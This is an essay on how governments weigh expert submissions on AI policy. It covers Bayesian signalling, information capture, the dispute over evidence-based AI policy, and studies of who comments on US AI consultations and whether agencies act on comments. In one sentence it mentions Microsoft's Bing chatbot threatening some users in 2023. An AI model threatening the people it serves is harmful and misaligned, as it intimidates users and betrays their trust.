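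Concern for reputation can make experts more honest or less honest. An expert who expects to advise officials again has a reason not to mislead them now. But experts who want to look competent may guess instead of admitting that they don't know, and they may tell officials what officials already believe. A researcher with an inconclusive result faces the same temptations.

The choice of test can also mislead, even if everyone reports the result honestly. A campaign group could design a test that flags every dangerous system and 42% of safe ones. If 300 of 1,000 systems were dangerous, the test would flag 594, including all 300 dangerous ones, so a warning would raise the official's estimate of the probability that a system is dangerous to just over 0.5. He would then restrict nearly 60% of systems when only 30% are dangerous, despite reasoning correctly.

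The developer in this example has no reason to submit a test, because the official starts with a prior belief of 0.3 and will leave the system alone unless something changes his mind. Little makes the same point about any sender who is already getting what he wants. Little doubts that models of this type, in which senders commit to a strategy before they know the facts, explain much real persuasion, but he thinks they suit commissioned studies whose results the receiver is certain to see.

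### Three tests and a thousand letters

An honest warning is four times as likely if the system is dangerous as if it is safe, so each one multiplies the odds of danger by four. The odds start at 3 to 7. One warning makes them 12 to 7, two make them 48 to 7, and three make them 192 to 7, a probability of about 0.96. This holds only if the tests are independent, meaning that a mistake in one doesn't make a mistake in another more likely.

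A thousand copies of one letter give an official only one signal, because the people who signed them ran no tests of their own. A study also counts as one signal when fifty commenters cite it, whoever they are.

| What the official receives | Probability that the system is dangerous |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.30 |
| One honest all-clear | 0.10 |
| One warning, when half of senders would warn regardless | 0.39 |
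| Three independent warnings, when half of senders would warn regardless | 0.59 |
| One honest warning | 0.63 |
| A thousand copies of one honest warning | 0.63 |
| Two independent honest warnings | 0.87 |
| Three independent honest warnings | 0.96 |

Three senders of doubtful honesty can still persuade the official if each decided separately what to say. This gives companies and campaigners a reason to make coordinated submissions look independent. Lyon and Maxwell (2004), in *Astroturf*, model a firm that secretly pays a group with similar views to lobby when the group otherwise wouldn't. They find that such payments make lobbying less informative and leave the decision-maker worse off.

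Honest researchers can also be less independent than they look. Three laboratories may use the same test questions, so a flaw in those questions would mislead all three. If there is an even chance that they have effectively run a single test, three warnings would raise the official's belief to 0.73, compared with 0.96 if the tests were independent. He would learn more from a fourth team if it used a different method.

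### What numbers can tell an official

In the models so far, the official wants to learn one fact. But many people write to say what they care about, and a thousand people who object to a risk may deserve more attention than one person who does, even if they all signed the same letter.

In the example, such letters would affect the threshold and not the probability. An official who acts above 0.5 treats the harm from a dangerous system as twice as bad as restricting it. If the letters convinced him that people regard the harm as four times as bad, his threshold would fall to 0.25. He would then restrict the system even though his belief that it is dangerous was still 0.3.

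*Formalizing the Theory*, part of a dissertation on how the public takes part in American rulemaking, proposes a similar change to the standard models. Most of these models hold a policymaker's political preferences fixed, so he can learn nothing from a pressure campaign. If commenters can also supply political information, such as how members of Congress may react, a campaign can change his priorities. *Why Study Public Participation in Bureaucratic Policymaking* argues that ordinary people can have real influence on agency policy only through organised campaigns, because individuals acting alone lack the means.

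The number of comments in a mass campaign is a crude measure of what people value, whatever effect the campaign has. Signing a prepared letter takes a few seconds, so it shows little about how strongly someone feels. The signers, like other commenters, are also not a representative sample of the public.

### When there is too much to read

The official in these models reads everything without effort, but real officials have limited time. Rasmusen (1993), in *Lobbying When the Decisionmaker Can Acquire Independent Information*, models politicians who weigh the effort of acquiring and processing information against the benefit of being re-elected. These politicians would like to rely on what lobbyists know without checking it.

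The American law professor Wagner (2010) argues in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* that the burden of reading submissions can give control of a rule to whoever files the most. She calls this information capture. US agencies do not limit what people file about a proposed rule. The law requires them to consider all of it, and commenters bear none of the burden of reading it. By contrast, appeal courts restrict the length and format of briefs, and trial judges can exclude evidence that wastes time.

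In Wagner's account, a well-funded group sends letters, memos, technical comments and petitions throughout the life of a rule. The agency's staff struggle to keep up, and so do smaller groups, which must read the same material to answer it. As the subject becomes more technical, those groups also find it harder to explain to donors why it matters. Some drop out. The agency then loses the people who would have pointed out which claims were wrong or trivial, and it faces a single group that can back its filings with a threat to sue.

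Wagner thinks information capture can happen without corruption, even to officials who are determined to resist it. Older theories of capture, by contrast, involve officials who hope for campaign money or a job in the industry. Information capture can even happen when the dominant group isn't trying to overwhelm anyone, because court rulings reward people for putting every possible point on the record.

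Wagner developed the argument from the EPA's rules on pollution and toxic substances. AI is similar in that the subject is technical and companies know much more about their systems than anyone else does. Officials who have only issued a request for information can leave a flood of filings unread, but they may then miss the good studies. If our official has time for only one submission in ten and picks them at random, the chance that he reads all three independent warnings is one in a thousand. In practice he would probably start with names he recognises, which puts a new research group with a sound test at a disadvantage.

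Wagner proposes panels of citizens or scientists to balance the dominant group, and a period early in drafting when agency staff can work without pressure or the threat of a lawsuit. She also wants judges to defer more to an agency when a balanced range of groups took part. Her proposal is weakest on how to decide when information is excessive, which she says she leaves to experiment. A strict page limit would stop a company from filing 2,000 pages of trivia, but it might also cut the appendix that officials need to check whether a safety test was any good.

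### How sure is sure enough?

The threshold for action depends on what is at stake. If a restriction would prevent the whole of a possible loss, it makes sense when

probability of danger × loss > cost of restricting.

The official should therefore act when the probability exceeds the cost divided by the loss. If the restriction costs 50 and the loss would be 100, in any unit, the threshold is 0.5, as in the example. If the loss were 500, the threshold would be 0.1, so he should restrict the system before reading any submissions, and an honest all-clear would be just enough to change his mind. If the loss were 60, the threshold would be about 0.83, and he would need two independent warnings before restricting the system.

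A minister who insists on 95% certainty before restricting anything ignores these differences. With a loss of 500 and one honest warning, she would accept an expected loss of about 316 to avoid spending 50. A standard like hers favours the policy already in place, so it delays regulation when companies may release a product unless the government objects. If companies need approval first, as with new medicines, demanding firm proof of safety delays the product instead, and gives the developer a strong reason to submit a test it otherwise had no reason to submit.

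Under this formula, someone can justify almost any restriction by imagining a large enough loss, however small its probability, and for unprecedented harms there is no record from which to estimate that probability. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for this reason that governments should not act on speculative estimates of future AI risks.

### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

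In 2024 Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and 16 co-authors, including Narayanan, published an online article calling for evidence-based AI policy. They wanted risks to meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopted "highly committal policy". Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that a standard set too high can prevent governments from ever getting the evidence.

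They argue, in part, that the existing evidence is skewed. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023. Researchers study what they can measure, so they know more about a model's openly hostile statements than about its subtler biases. A good record can also be misleading. Engineers neglected warnings about the space shuttle Challenger partly because it had already flown nine times without disaster.

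Bayesian arithmetic supports the last point. Suppose a dangerous system causes a visible accident in one use out of 50. After nine uses without an accident, our official's belief that the system is dangerous should fall only from 0.30 to 0.26. A lack of observed harm should reassure the official only if a dangerous system would probably have caused visible harm by then.

Casper and colleagues also point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more research to delay regulation. This history justifies some suspicion of such calls, but it doesn't show that any particular one is insincere or wrong. They also complain that five of the article's 17 authors had company ties that it didn't disclose. As in the signalling example, this is information about the sender and doesn't affect whether the argument is sound, though a reader deciding how far to trust the authors would want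 to know it.

Casper and colleagues base their main proposal on a distinction between substantive and process regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, while process rules govern how they go about it, for instance by making them register large models or report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, since those produce the missing evidence. Of the 15 process measures they list, by their count in February 2025, the European Union had adopted 14 at least in part, and Britain and the United States one each.

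The running example gives a rough value for such a rule. With no test, the official leaves the system alone and faces an expected loss of 30. If the law made the developer run an honest test, the official would restrict the system after a warning and leave it alone after an all-clear, and his expected loss would fall to 25. The rule is therefore worth having if it costs less than 5, a tenth of the cost of the restriction. If the restriction cost 70, the rule would be worth nothing, because a single warning would be too weak to change his decision.

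Bommasani's group had moved closer to this position by July 2025, when all 17 authors and three new ones published a fuller article in the journal Science. They acknowledged that tobacco and fossil fuel companies had exploited uncertainty, and they listed the positions several authors held at companies. They asked governments to encourage testing before release, require large developers to disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harm after release and protect independent researchers from legal threats. Most of these proposals have a counterpart among the 15 measures.

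The two groups still differ over how much harm a mistaken rule can do. The Science article warns that acting early may produce ineffective or unnecessary measures, and argues that disclosure duties shouldn't burden developers unduly or depend entirely on crude proxies such as the computing power used in training. Casper and colleagues defend such proxies for process rules. The worst outcome they foresee is that some companies fill in more forms than regulators intended, a risk they call practically negligible. They seem to dismiss this risk too quickly, since forms burden a small developer more than a large one, and a poor proxy can direct officials to the wrong systems for years.

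Early rules can also be hard to undo once companies have paid to comply and an agency has hired staff to enforce them. In the earlier example, the official has received one honest warning and faces a restriction that costs 50 and a possible loss of 100. If he restricts the system now and can't reverse the decision, the cost is 50. If he waits for a second independent test and follows its result, the expected cost is about 42, provided the system does no damage in the meantime. Waiting is better as long as a dangerous system has less than a one in three chance of doing its damage before the second result arrives.

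If he could instead repeal the restriction after an all-clear, having spent only 10 of the 50, that figure would drop to one in six. A rule that is easy to repeal needs much less urgency to justify it. Some AI rules have been very easy to repeal. President Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI in January 2025, within days of taking office. A statute usually takes longer to repeal, so the case for waiting before passing one is stronger.

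Casper and colleagues also consider the objection that process rules lead to stricter rules. They reply that this would happen only if the new information persuaded policymakers, and that a democracy shouldn't protect itself from information. Their reply assumes that somebody reads the information. Nine of their 15 measures require developers to document something, and Wagner's argument suggests that developers would have little reason to keep those documents short. Casper and colleagues would publish redacted versions and let courts compare different developers' paperwork, so that officials wouldn't have to do all the reading.

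## What submissions on AI policy contain

Most submissions to AI consultations are short letters from private individuals and contain little or no research. The technical evidence comes mainly from organisations, which send far fewer submissions and disagree about whether AI companies should face binding rules.

### Who writes, and about what

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy invited ideas for the US AI Action Plan from 6 February to 15 March 2025, and published 10,068 responses that April. NITRD, the federal computing research programme that posted them online, first removed duplicates and off-topic responses. *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), an analysis by the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), attributes 9,313 of the responses to individuals. About 40% of these were anonymous or used an obvious pseudonym. More than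 90% were negative and extremely short, and IFP found no policy substance in them. About 95% concerned AI and copyright, often the effect on artists. The White House announcement described responses on subjects from chip manufacturing to scientific research and did not mention copyright.

Letters like these sometimes come from organised campaigns. In their study of citations, Tran and colleagues found that a film artist and the owner of a small animation business had sent nearly identical letters opposing copyright exceptions for AI companies.

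Individuals also outnumbered organisations in two earlier American consultations, but not in an Australian one. The table combines figures from IFP, Aaronson and Moreno, and NTIA's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024), which reports on a 2023 consultation about holding AI developers to account.

| Consultation | Submissions | From individuals | From universities and other research bodies |
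| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Australia, responsible AI (2023) | 447 published | 36% | 15% |
| NTIA, AI accountability (2023) | Over 1,440 | About 87% | About 2% |
| NTIA, open-weight models (2024) | 326 | 74% | 8% |
| US AI Action Plan (2025) | 10,068 | 93% | Under 8%, including all other organisations |

In its 2023 consultation, NTIA asked 34 questions about audits, certification and similar checks on AI systems, and one of its employees read every comment. Individuals sent about 1,250 comments and organisations sent about 175. Of the comments from organisations, 48% came from industry, 37% from nonprofit groups and 15% (about 26 comments) from research bodies.

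Imbue, an AI company that had also commented, published two analyses of the docket. For one of them, *The need for trust*, Imbue had a language model answer yes-or-no questions about each individual comment. It refined the questions by checking the model's answers against those of staff and a larger group of volunteers or hired readers. Individuals worried about copyright and their own livelihoods far more often than about deepfakes, misinformation or whether AI systems share human values, a question that occupies many safety researchers. Two thirds described harm to some group, but only 9% described harm to themselves. Three quarters wanted regulation.

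Artists made up 21% of these commenters but only 1.6% of the American workforce, so the commenters' priorities don't represent the public's. Imbue also points out that people may care about risks they didn't mention, and that a request from the Commerce Department naturally attracts comments about income and property.

Organisations wrote mainly about methods of regulation. According to Imbue's *Where are the good policy ideas?*, companies and industry groups generally wanted to regulate themselves, while nonprofits and academics wanted enforceable law. Twenty companies used the phrase "risk-based" for a type of regulation, and Imbue was the only one of them to oppose it, so it is a party to the dispute when it criticises the others. It complained that many companies proposed audits or transparency reports without naming the harm these would prevent. This still matters a good deal for safety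 research, because researchers can't test whether an audit works if nobody has said what harm it should prevent.

Companies and academic groups agreed on one technical document, the framework for managing AI risk from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). More than half of the companies and over a third of the academic groups mentioned NIST, and Imbue found only favourable references to the framework. A researcher with a new safety test might therefore gain wider support by getting it into the framework than by defending it alone in a comment.

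*Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar division two years later in the Action Plan responses. It used topic modelling, in which software finds groups of words that tend to occur together. Individuals wrote about AI's effects on life, while other commenters wrote more about its development, which was closer to the finished plan's emphasis.

### How companies wrote about safety

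Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, examined the Action Plan responses in more detail. They read 45 closely and used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to classify all 10,068. The model identified each sender, discarded responses that it judged off-topic or too vague, and gave the rest up to two of six outlooks:

- Accelerationists want fast development and little regulation.
- Responsible AI advocates want fairness, transparency and accountability.
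- Open AI innovators want open-source models and shared data.
- Safety advocates want to reduce long-term and catastrophic risks.
- Public interest advocates want to protect rights, creators and communities.
- National security hawks treat AI as an asset in competition between countries.

Before choosing Gemini, the researchers compared it with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The two models agreed about 99% of the time on the type of sender and about 85% of the time on outlook. This suggests the labels are consistent, but both models can make the same mistake. Carvão and colleagues corrected a few errors by hand and do not report a systematic comparison with human readers.

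The definition of a safety advocate is also narrow. A comment with evidence that biased medical software endangers patients would probably count as "responsible AI" or "public interest" instead. The model was also instructed to label a comment as "national security" if it stressed American leadership in international competition. The government had asked how to sustain America's "AI dominance", so commenters had good reason to write in those terms, whatever policies they wanted.

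In the close reading, Carvão and colleagues found that technology companies rarely argued for safety. OpenAI and Meta warned that differing state laws would slow development. IBM preferred voluntary assessments to mandatory outside audits. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed requirements based on "speculative fear", much as others had demanded stronger evidence before regulation.

The main exception was Anthropic, which wanted the government to keep its AI Safety Institute and build its own capacity to test powerful models. It also said that developers should have to test for critical national security risks if there was evidence of them. Anthropic made its case largely in the language of the request and emphasized foreign adversaries. Carvão and colleagues class it as both a safety advocate and a national security hawk. They also class Intel as a safety advocate, but Intel mostly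 recommended hardware that protects data from intruders, which is closer to ordinary computer security.

IFP reached a similar result by another method. It used AI to extract 4,784 recommendations from 721 submissions by organisations, and sorted them into 20 overlapping topics. Of these recommendations, 605 (about 13%) concerned gathering evidence about AI's risks, compared with 1,129 on infrastructure. Organisations suggested standard tests for dangerous abilities, incident reporting, research into how models work internally, and government responses planned in advance for different findings. IFP found that developers of the most advanced models tended to avoid this topic.

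Support for safety measures was therefore fairly common outside those companies. IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, counted 755 comments from organisations and found that many of these organisations wanted some kind of guardrail on high-risk uses. But officials received little encouragement to collect risk evidence from the developers, who are best placed to supply it.

Carvão and colleagues contrast the industry with civil society, but their machine-sorted civil society group is much broader than the nonprofits, campaign groups and similar bodies the term usually covers. It includes private individuals, universities, governments, large companies outside technology such as PepsiCo, and every trade association, even those that represent technology companies. The group contains 9,318 responses, compared with 16 from "Big Tech" and 249 from other technology companies and investors;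 485 were discarded.

IFP's count implies that individuals make up roughly 95% of that group, and nearly all of them wrote about copyright. Carvão and colleagues report that civil society wants bias audits and legal remedies, but this finding mostly describes a few academic and advocacy organisations from the close reading, such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation. The chart of 9,318 responses is therefore not a reliable guide to what nonprofit groups think.

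### Which commenters cite evidence

Tran and colleagues studied which sources commenters cite. They searched the Federal Register, the US government's journal of official notices, for terms such as "large language model" and got 208 results. They kept 40 dockets from ten agencies, all closely related to AI and followed by a government response such as guidance or a report. This excludes consultations that officials abandoned, where research presumably had the least effect.

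The 40 dockets contained 13,698 comments. The researchers removed the 10,452 that were under two pages, because earlier work suggested that such short comments seldom have much substance. They also removed copied letters, unreadable files and any attachment after the first, which left 2,664 comments. One of their main regressions lists only 26 dockets, perhaps because no comments from the other 14 survived these cuts.

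Gemini 2.5 Flash then extracted the citations, with separate instructions for hyperlinks, footnotes and reference lists. To check the results, the researchers marked up 101 comments by hand. About 82% of the sentences the model picked out contained a citation, and it found about 90% of those the researchers had marked. It was slightly less reliable on links and footnotes. This produced 26,540 citations. Just over half were to websites, a fifth to research articles, another fifth to government documents and the remaining 6% to legal sources.

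Longer comments cite more sources, so a simple count would favour commenters who write longer comments. Tran and colleagues used regressions to estimate how many sources each type of commenter would cite in comments of the same length. The regressions also account for organisations that comment repeatedly and for differences between dockets. A business comment of typical length had about four citations. The table compares other commenters with businesses.

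| Commenter | All sources | Research articles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Business | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| University | 2.40 | 8.16 |
| Civil society organisation | 2.32 | 3.39 |
| Government body | 2.15 | 5.57 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 1.13 |
| Individual | 0.62 | 0.61 |

Universities use research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. The study gives the ratio as 8.16 in a figure but 7.84 in its text, and the coefficients in the appendix produce 7.84. The difference between trade associations and businesses in their use of research articles is small enough to be chance.

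These gaps are large. In the regression, doubling a comment's length multiplies its expected citations by about 2.4, so a business would have to write twice as much as a university to cite as many sources.

Tran and colleagues suggest that institutions cite the kind of knowledge they produce, so universities cite research and government bodies cite government documents. This fits universities well. But government bodies cited government documents 3.41 times as often as businesses did and research articles 5.57 times as often, so they differed from businesses more in citing research. The estimates for government bodies are imprecise.

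Trade associations cited legal sources 3.33 times as often as businesses did. The researchers think the two may divide the work, with companies writing from experience and their associations making the legal case. If so, a company's own comment contains only part of the evidence that its side submits to an agency.

### Preprints and self-citation

Preprints accounted for 1,867 of 4,451 citations to research articles, or 41.9%. Tran and colleagues recorded each article's status on the day of the comment, so an article that later passed peer review still counts as a preprint. The raw share of preprints ranged from 26% among trade associations to 51% among civil society organisations. After adjusting for length and for differences between individual organisations, the researchers found no reliable difference between types of commenter.

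Comments can cite preprints, which helps safety researchers with a recent result because journal review can easily take longer than a comment period. But officials then often have to judge a study before independent reviewers have done so. Of the 921 different preprints in the comments, 43.5% later appeared in a peer-reviewed publication. Many of the others were recent and may still pass peer review, though that wouldn't guarantee that their findings were right.

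In the study, 55.8% of 779 commenters also cited their own organisation's work at least once. The top 5%, or 38 commenters, made 2,093 of the 3,817 self-citations (54.8%). They were 13 civil society organisations, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. Some of this concentration would be expected if a few organisations answer many consultations at length, because the 54.8% is not adjusted for how much each one wrote.

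Tran and colleagues worry that heavy self-citation narrows the evidence officials see. This is a fair concern when an organisation cites its own opinion pieces to make a claim look well supported. But a laboratory that has run the only test of a new model's safeguards can only report it by citing itself. To separate the two cases, someone would have to check whether other work on the question existed and whether the commenter mentioned it.

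In the study's discussion, Tran and colleagues also write that businesses most often refer to their own research, but their table contradicts this. Among the research works that universities cited, 40.3% were their own, compared with 15.6% for businesses. When businesses did cite their own research, 64.1% of the citations were to preprints, compared with 38.5% for universities. They present this difference as a lead for later work, and it rests on only 117 business self-citations. Their method also detects self-citation more reliably in research articles than on websites, so it may undercount self-citations by businesses, which mostly cite websites.

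### Citing widely and arguing narrowly

The researchers use Pielke's roles to interpret their results. They class civil society organisations as honest brokers because these groups cite every kind of source, and businesses as issue advocates because they cite less and rely on websites. They describe universities as close to science arbiters.

The data do not support these labels. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that they did not record which policies a comment supports, so they cannot tell whether it widens the choice of policies. A campaign group that wants to ban a technology can cite many studies, court cases and official reports that all favour a ban. A company could set out several workable options without citing anything. Universities may cite research and then recommend a policy, which a science arbiter would not do.

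Furnas and colleagues, whose work the researchers mention, studied the science cited by American congressional committees and think tanks, and found that only 5% of the papers were cited by both political sides. Both sides can cite a lot of research and still select what suits them. A better test of the honest broker label would be to have people read a sample of comments and record how many policies each one discusses and whether it mentions evidence against the policy it supports.

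Tran and colleagues also find little support for the idea that public comments alone let businesses achieve information capture. Their results count against one version of this idea, in which companies overwhelm officials with references. But Wagner was concerned with the total amount officials have to read, and comparing comments at equal length leaves most of that out. Businesses sent 709 of the 2,664 comments, more than any other group, so they could cite fewer sources per page and still give officials more pages to read. The researchers also excluded supplementary attachments, which may contain some of the longest material.

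The two-page minimum removed at least 8,327 comments from individuals, so the finding that individuals cite few sources describes only the small minority who wrote two pages or more. Including the shorter comments would probably lower individuals' average number of citations further. But the minimum could also exclude a specialist who reported a decisive measurement in one page.

### The limits of counting

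Counts of this kind are useful for showing who raised a subject and whose research reached the docket, but they depend heavily on what the counter considers substantive. IFP dismissed more than 90% of individuals' Action Plan responses as non-substantive, while Carvão and colleagues discarded only about 5% of all responses to the same request. An official can learn what a writer objects to from a blunt letter that calls AI training theft, even if the letter contains no policy design.

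None of these studies measures how much AI safety research the submissions contain. In the citation study, "research article" covers a paper on wages as well as an experiment on a model's safeguards. The eightfold difference between universities and businesses is therefore some indication of academic habits, but a much weaker one of how often officials receive evidence on serious harm. Measuring that would require sorting the 5,364 citations to research articles by subject.

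Comments may also be becoming a weaker guide to the people who send them. Arsenault and Kreps (2026), in *Whose Voice Counts?*, asked people to draft public comments with and without a language model, and found that the model made writing significantly easier. This may help people who know something useful but struggle with official documents. It also makes a long, fluent comment with many references weaker evidence that its author has spent time on the question.

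Even a perfect count of citations would not show how much the cited research influenced policy. Tran and colleagues could not measure the effect of citations because many of the proposals and requests in their collection had not led to regulation. When an agency has published a draft rule, researchers can at least compare it with the final version and look for changes that commenters asked for, but a request for information has no draft to compare.

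## Whether governments change policy after reading submissions

US agencies often revise a draft rule after a comment period, and they sometimes adopt a commenter's wording. But when they cite a comment, they usually leave the rule unchanged, and they revise many provisions that nobody seems to have commented on. There is much less evidence about AI policy, because few AI consultations have produced both a draft and a final rule to compare.

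### How often a reply comes with a change

Tran and colleagues summarise a study by Love of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, which gives the clearest measurement of how often agencies acknowledge comments without acting on them. About two thirds of the agencies' citations of comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that they do this to build a record that will stand up in court while keeping control of the policy.

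The remaining third doesn't measure influence, since an agency can cite a comment alongside a change it already planned to make. A citation without a change also doesn't always mean the commenter failed, since they may have written to support the draft.

*Quantifying the substantive influence of public comment* (2025) gives a much more favourable figure. It covers 108 environmental impact statements, the studies that US agencies prepare before major decisions affecting the environment, and attributes substantive changes in 62% of them to comments. Much of the difference from Love could come from what each study counts. If an agency received 20 separate requests and had a 5% chance of granting each one, it would have a 64% chance of granting at least one.

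Stuart Shapiro's *When Will They Listen?* identified 708 issues that commenters had raised about 12 rules from seven agencies. Each rule had an economic effect of at least $100 million. The agencies made changes on 42% of the issues, but whether they agreed depended heavily on the kind of comment.

| Kind of comment | Share with which agencies agreed |
| --- | --- |
| Request for clearer wording | 54% |
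| Request for a substantive change | 38% |
| Economic argument | 29% |
| Legal objection | 14% |

Agencies wrote their longest replies to legal objections, which they accepted least often. They also wrote longer replies to issues raised by several commenters than to those raised by one, but they were no more likely to make substantive changes in response.

Even the 38% figure may overstate how much submissions influence policy. Shapiro suggests that agencies may propose more than they want so they can give something up and look responsive. They may also look for requests they can grant without changing the core of the rule. A researcher whose request succeeds for either reason has had little influence on the policy.

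The largest collection of evidence is Spangher, Peale and colleagues' *DOCKET* (2026), which covers 42.3 million comments and 22,400 final rules from 44 agencies. *DOCKET* used language models to split rules into single provisions and comments into single claims, and then to match the two. Among comments on provisions that agencies modified, the agencies took wording directly from 10.8% and adopted the substance of another 11.8% in their own words. Among comments on provisions they added, the figures were 26% and 32%.

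These percentages cover only comments on text that agencies changed or added, and leave out comments on provisions they kept or dropped, so they don't give an overall success rate. In the 6,954 dockets that contained both a draft and a final rule, agencies kept about 49% of the proposed provisions unchanged, modified under 8% and dropped 43%.

Similar wording is also limited evidence that a comment influenced a rule, because both may have drawn on the same statute or industry standard. For added provisions, the model compared the comment only with the final rule. Human readers agreed with 80% of a sample of the "direct" labels, but they were also judging similarity.

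Spangher and colleagues found that when an agency agreed with a comment in its reply, the comment's wording appeared in the rule 74% of the time. When the agency only acknowledged the comment, the figure was 2.5%, almost the same as the 2.6% for comments it disagreed with.

### Business, Congress and mass campaigns

Researchers have disagreed for decades about whether agencies favour business. Early studies found little sign that they do. In *A Bias Towards Business?*, Yackee and Yackee (2006) examined more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They concluded that business commenters, but not other commenters, influenced the content of final rules, and that business had more influence when it submitted a larger share of the comments.

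Businesses may get the changes they want because officials fear or favour them, or because they know which parts of a draft won't work in practice and can prove it. A university with equally good data but little political weight should do as well if officials respond to evidence, but its data would help it little if they respond to power. The result doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, and it predates the online docket, which made commenting much easier.

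Attention from Congress also seems to limit interest groups' influence on regulations. Susan Webb Yackee (2006), in *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations*, studied 40 rules and 1,444 comments from these groups, and found this effect for attention from Congress but not from the president.

Mass comment campaigns have a weaker record. *Lost in the Flood?* (Balla, Beck and colleagues, 2019) examined more than 1,000 campaigns on EPA rules between 2012 and 2016. The EPA referred to detailed comments more often than to form letters, and its changes to the rules, such as a new starting date or a different number of regulated companies, matched the requests in detailed comments better. Balla and colleagues took this to suggest that legal duties outweigh political pressure, but they caution that their data can't show whether campaigns had a direct influence.

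In *Policy Influence*, a chapter of his dissertation on rulemaking, Devin Judge-Lord objects to comparing technical comments with form letters, because the same organisation can use both to seek the same result. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, has lawyers who write long technical comments and a digital team that collects form letters, so it makes little sense to ask which of the two the EPA cited more. Judge-Lord instead grouped organisations into coalitions and checked, for a random sample of rules, whether each coalition got what it wanted.

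He still found little evidence that pressure campaigns directly made coalitions more successful. Coalitions did better when they brought in more members of Congress, and campaigns made legislators more likely to get involved. But legislators sided disproportionately with coalitions led by business, whereas public interest groups ran most of the campaigns.

Campaigns could still have an effect that this result doesn't show. If groups launch them mainly when they expect to lose, campaigns will look useless even if they turn some likely losses into wins. The finding that support from allies in Congress is associated with success is more practical for safety researchers. A campaign group that takes up a researcher's study may help her more by persuading a legislator to ask the agency about it than by collecting another 10,000 signatures.

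### Following single obligations through a rule

A long rule may contain hundreds of separate obligations, such as deadlines or duties to report, and a commenter usually cares about only a few. Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, therefore compared drafts with final rules one obligation at a time. They used 70,075 comments on 36 EPA rulemakings and found 12,243 usable obligations in 29 of them.

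The EPA revised 69% of the 168 obligations that at least five commenters had addressed, compared with 51.5% of the others. At the lower rate, it would have revised about 87 of the 168 instead of about 116. Even if comments caused the whole difference, they would account for only about 29 extra revisions.

The comments may not have caused the revisions. Rulemakings that draw many comments may also be the ones most changed by other things, such as a lawsuit or a new administration. When Fan and Yao compared obligations within the same rulemaking, the heavily discussed ones had 1.54 times the odds of revision (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 2.87). That result is compatible with a slight negative association, no association, or a large positive one.

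Using a model, Fan and Yao found comments on only 684 of the 12,243 obligations. Even if the EPA had revised all 684, about nine in ten of its revisions would have been to obligations that no commenter addressed. Fan and Yao point to other likely causes of the revisions, including White House review, legal deadlines and the agency's own technical reassessments.

The figure probably understates what experts commented on. In the EPA records that Fan and Yao sampled, 57% of comments consisted only of an attached file. They recovered the text of 1,634 attachments from the chosen rulemakings and left out the rest. Organisations often put their technical arguments in attachments, so detailed reports may have addressed some of the apparently ignored obligations.

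Fan and Yao also found that opposition did not make revision more likely. The EPA revised 62.3% of obligations with at least one opponent and 68.3% of those with at least one supporter, a difference that could be due to chance. This is evidence against the idea that the agency counts comments as votes. It is weaker evidence about whether opponents got the changes they wanted, because "revised" covers anything from minor rewording to the removal of the whole obligation.

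Software was poor at distinguishing editorial changes from substantive ones. Fan and Yao first used it to classify revisions by how similar the old and new texts were, then had two people read the cases blind. The software and the readers agreed only slightly more often than chance. Among the heavily discussed obligations, the readers' corrections cut the number of changes classed as editorial from 58 to 15. Text similarity can miss a substantive change because, for example, if a draft gave companies 90 days to report an accident and the final rule gave them 10, the two texts would differ by only one number.

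Estimates of how much rules change vary just as widely. According to Leahey's *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule*, agencies drop or replace most of the obligations they propose. Spangher and colleagues estimated that 57% survive, and Fan and Yao classed fewer than 2% of the EPA's proposed obligations as dropped. The three studies used different samples and different tests for whether a reworded obligation was still the same obligation. Researchers can't say what share of the changes comments caused until they agree on what counts as a change.

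### Whether comments change the science

*Public Comments' Influence on Science Use in U.S. Rulemaking* (Costa, Desmarais and Hird, 2019) examines whether comments change the studies an agency relies on, a question that matters more to researchers. It studies one major EPA proposal on hazardous air pollutants. For a rule of this size, the EPA publishes a regulatory impact analysis, which estimates the costs and benefits and cites research to support the estimates.

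The researchers looked at how the research the EPA cited changed after the comment period, and measured how closely the text of each comment resembled the text of the studies. If the EPA added research that resembled one group's comments more than another's, the researchers took this as a sign that the first group had more influence on the evidence.

Members of Congress and industry groups had the strongest effect. Costa and colleagues link this to the "iron triangle", an old theory of American government in which an agency, the legislators who specialise in its field and the industry it regulates exchange information mostly with one another. On this account, universities can submit many good studies and still have less effect on the agency's evidence than a company or a senator.

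The design has an advantage over studies of policy positions. Costa and colleagues note that many commenters want the same change in a rule, which makes it hard to say who obtained it. The influence of a particular body of research is easier to trace, because few people would independently bring the same obscure measurement to an agency's attention.

But a resemblance between two papers is weaker evidence than a traced citation. Two papers on mercury from power stations will share a lot of vocabulary, even if a commenter sent one and the EPA's own staff found the other. The strong result for members of Congress is also hard to interpret, since legislators rarely do research themselves. They may have passed on studies from companies or universities in their districts, or the EPA may have looked for evidence on the points that worried legislators. These results also come from a single rule.

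Costa and colleagues also measured a change in the agency's reasoning. This goes beyond acknowledging a study, but it need not change what anyone has to do. An agency can add a study to its analysis because a commenter threatened to sue, and leave every emission limit as it was. Boswell would call this substantiating use, in which an agency uses research to give authority to a decision it has already made.

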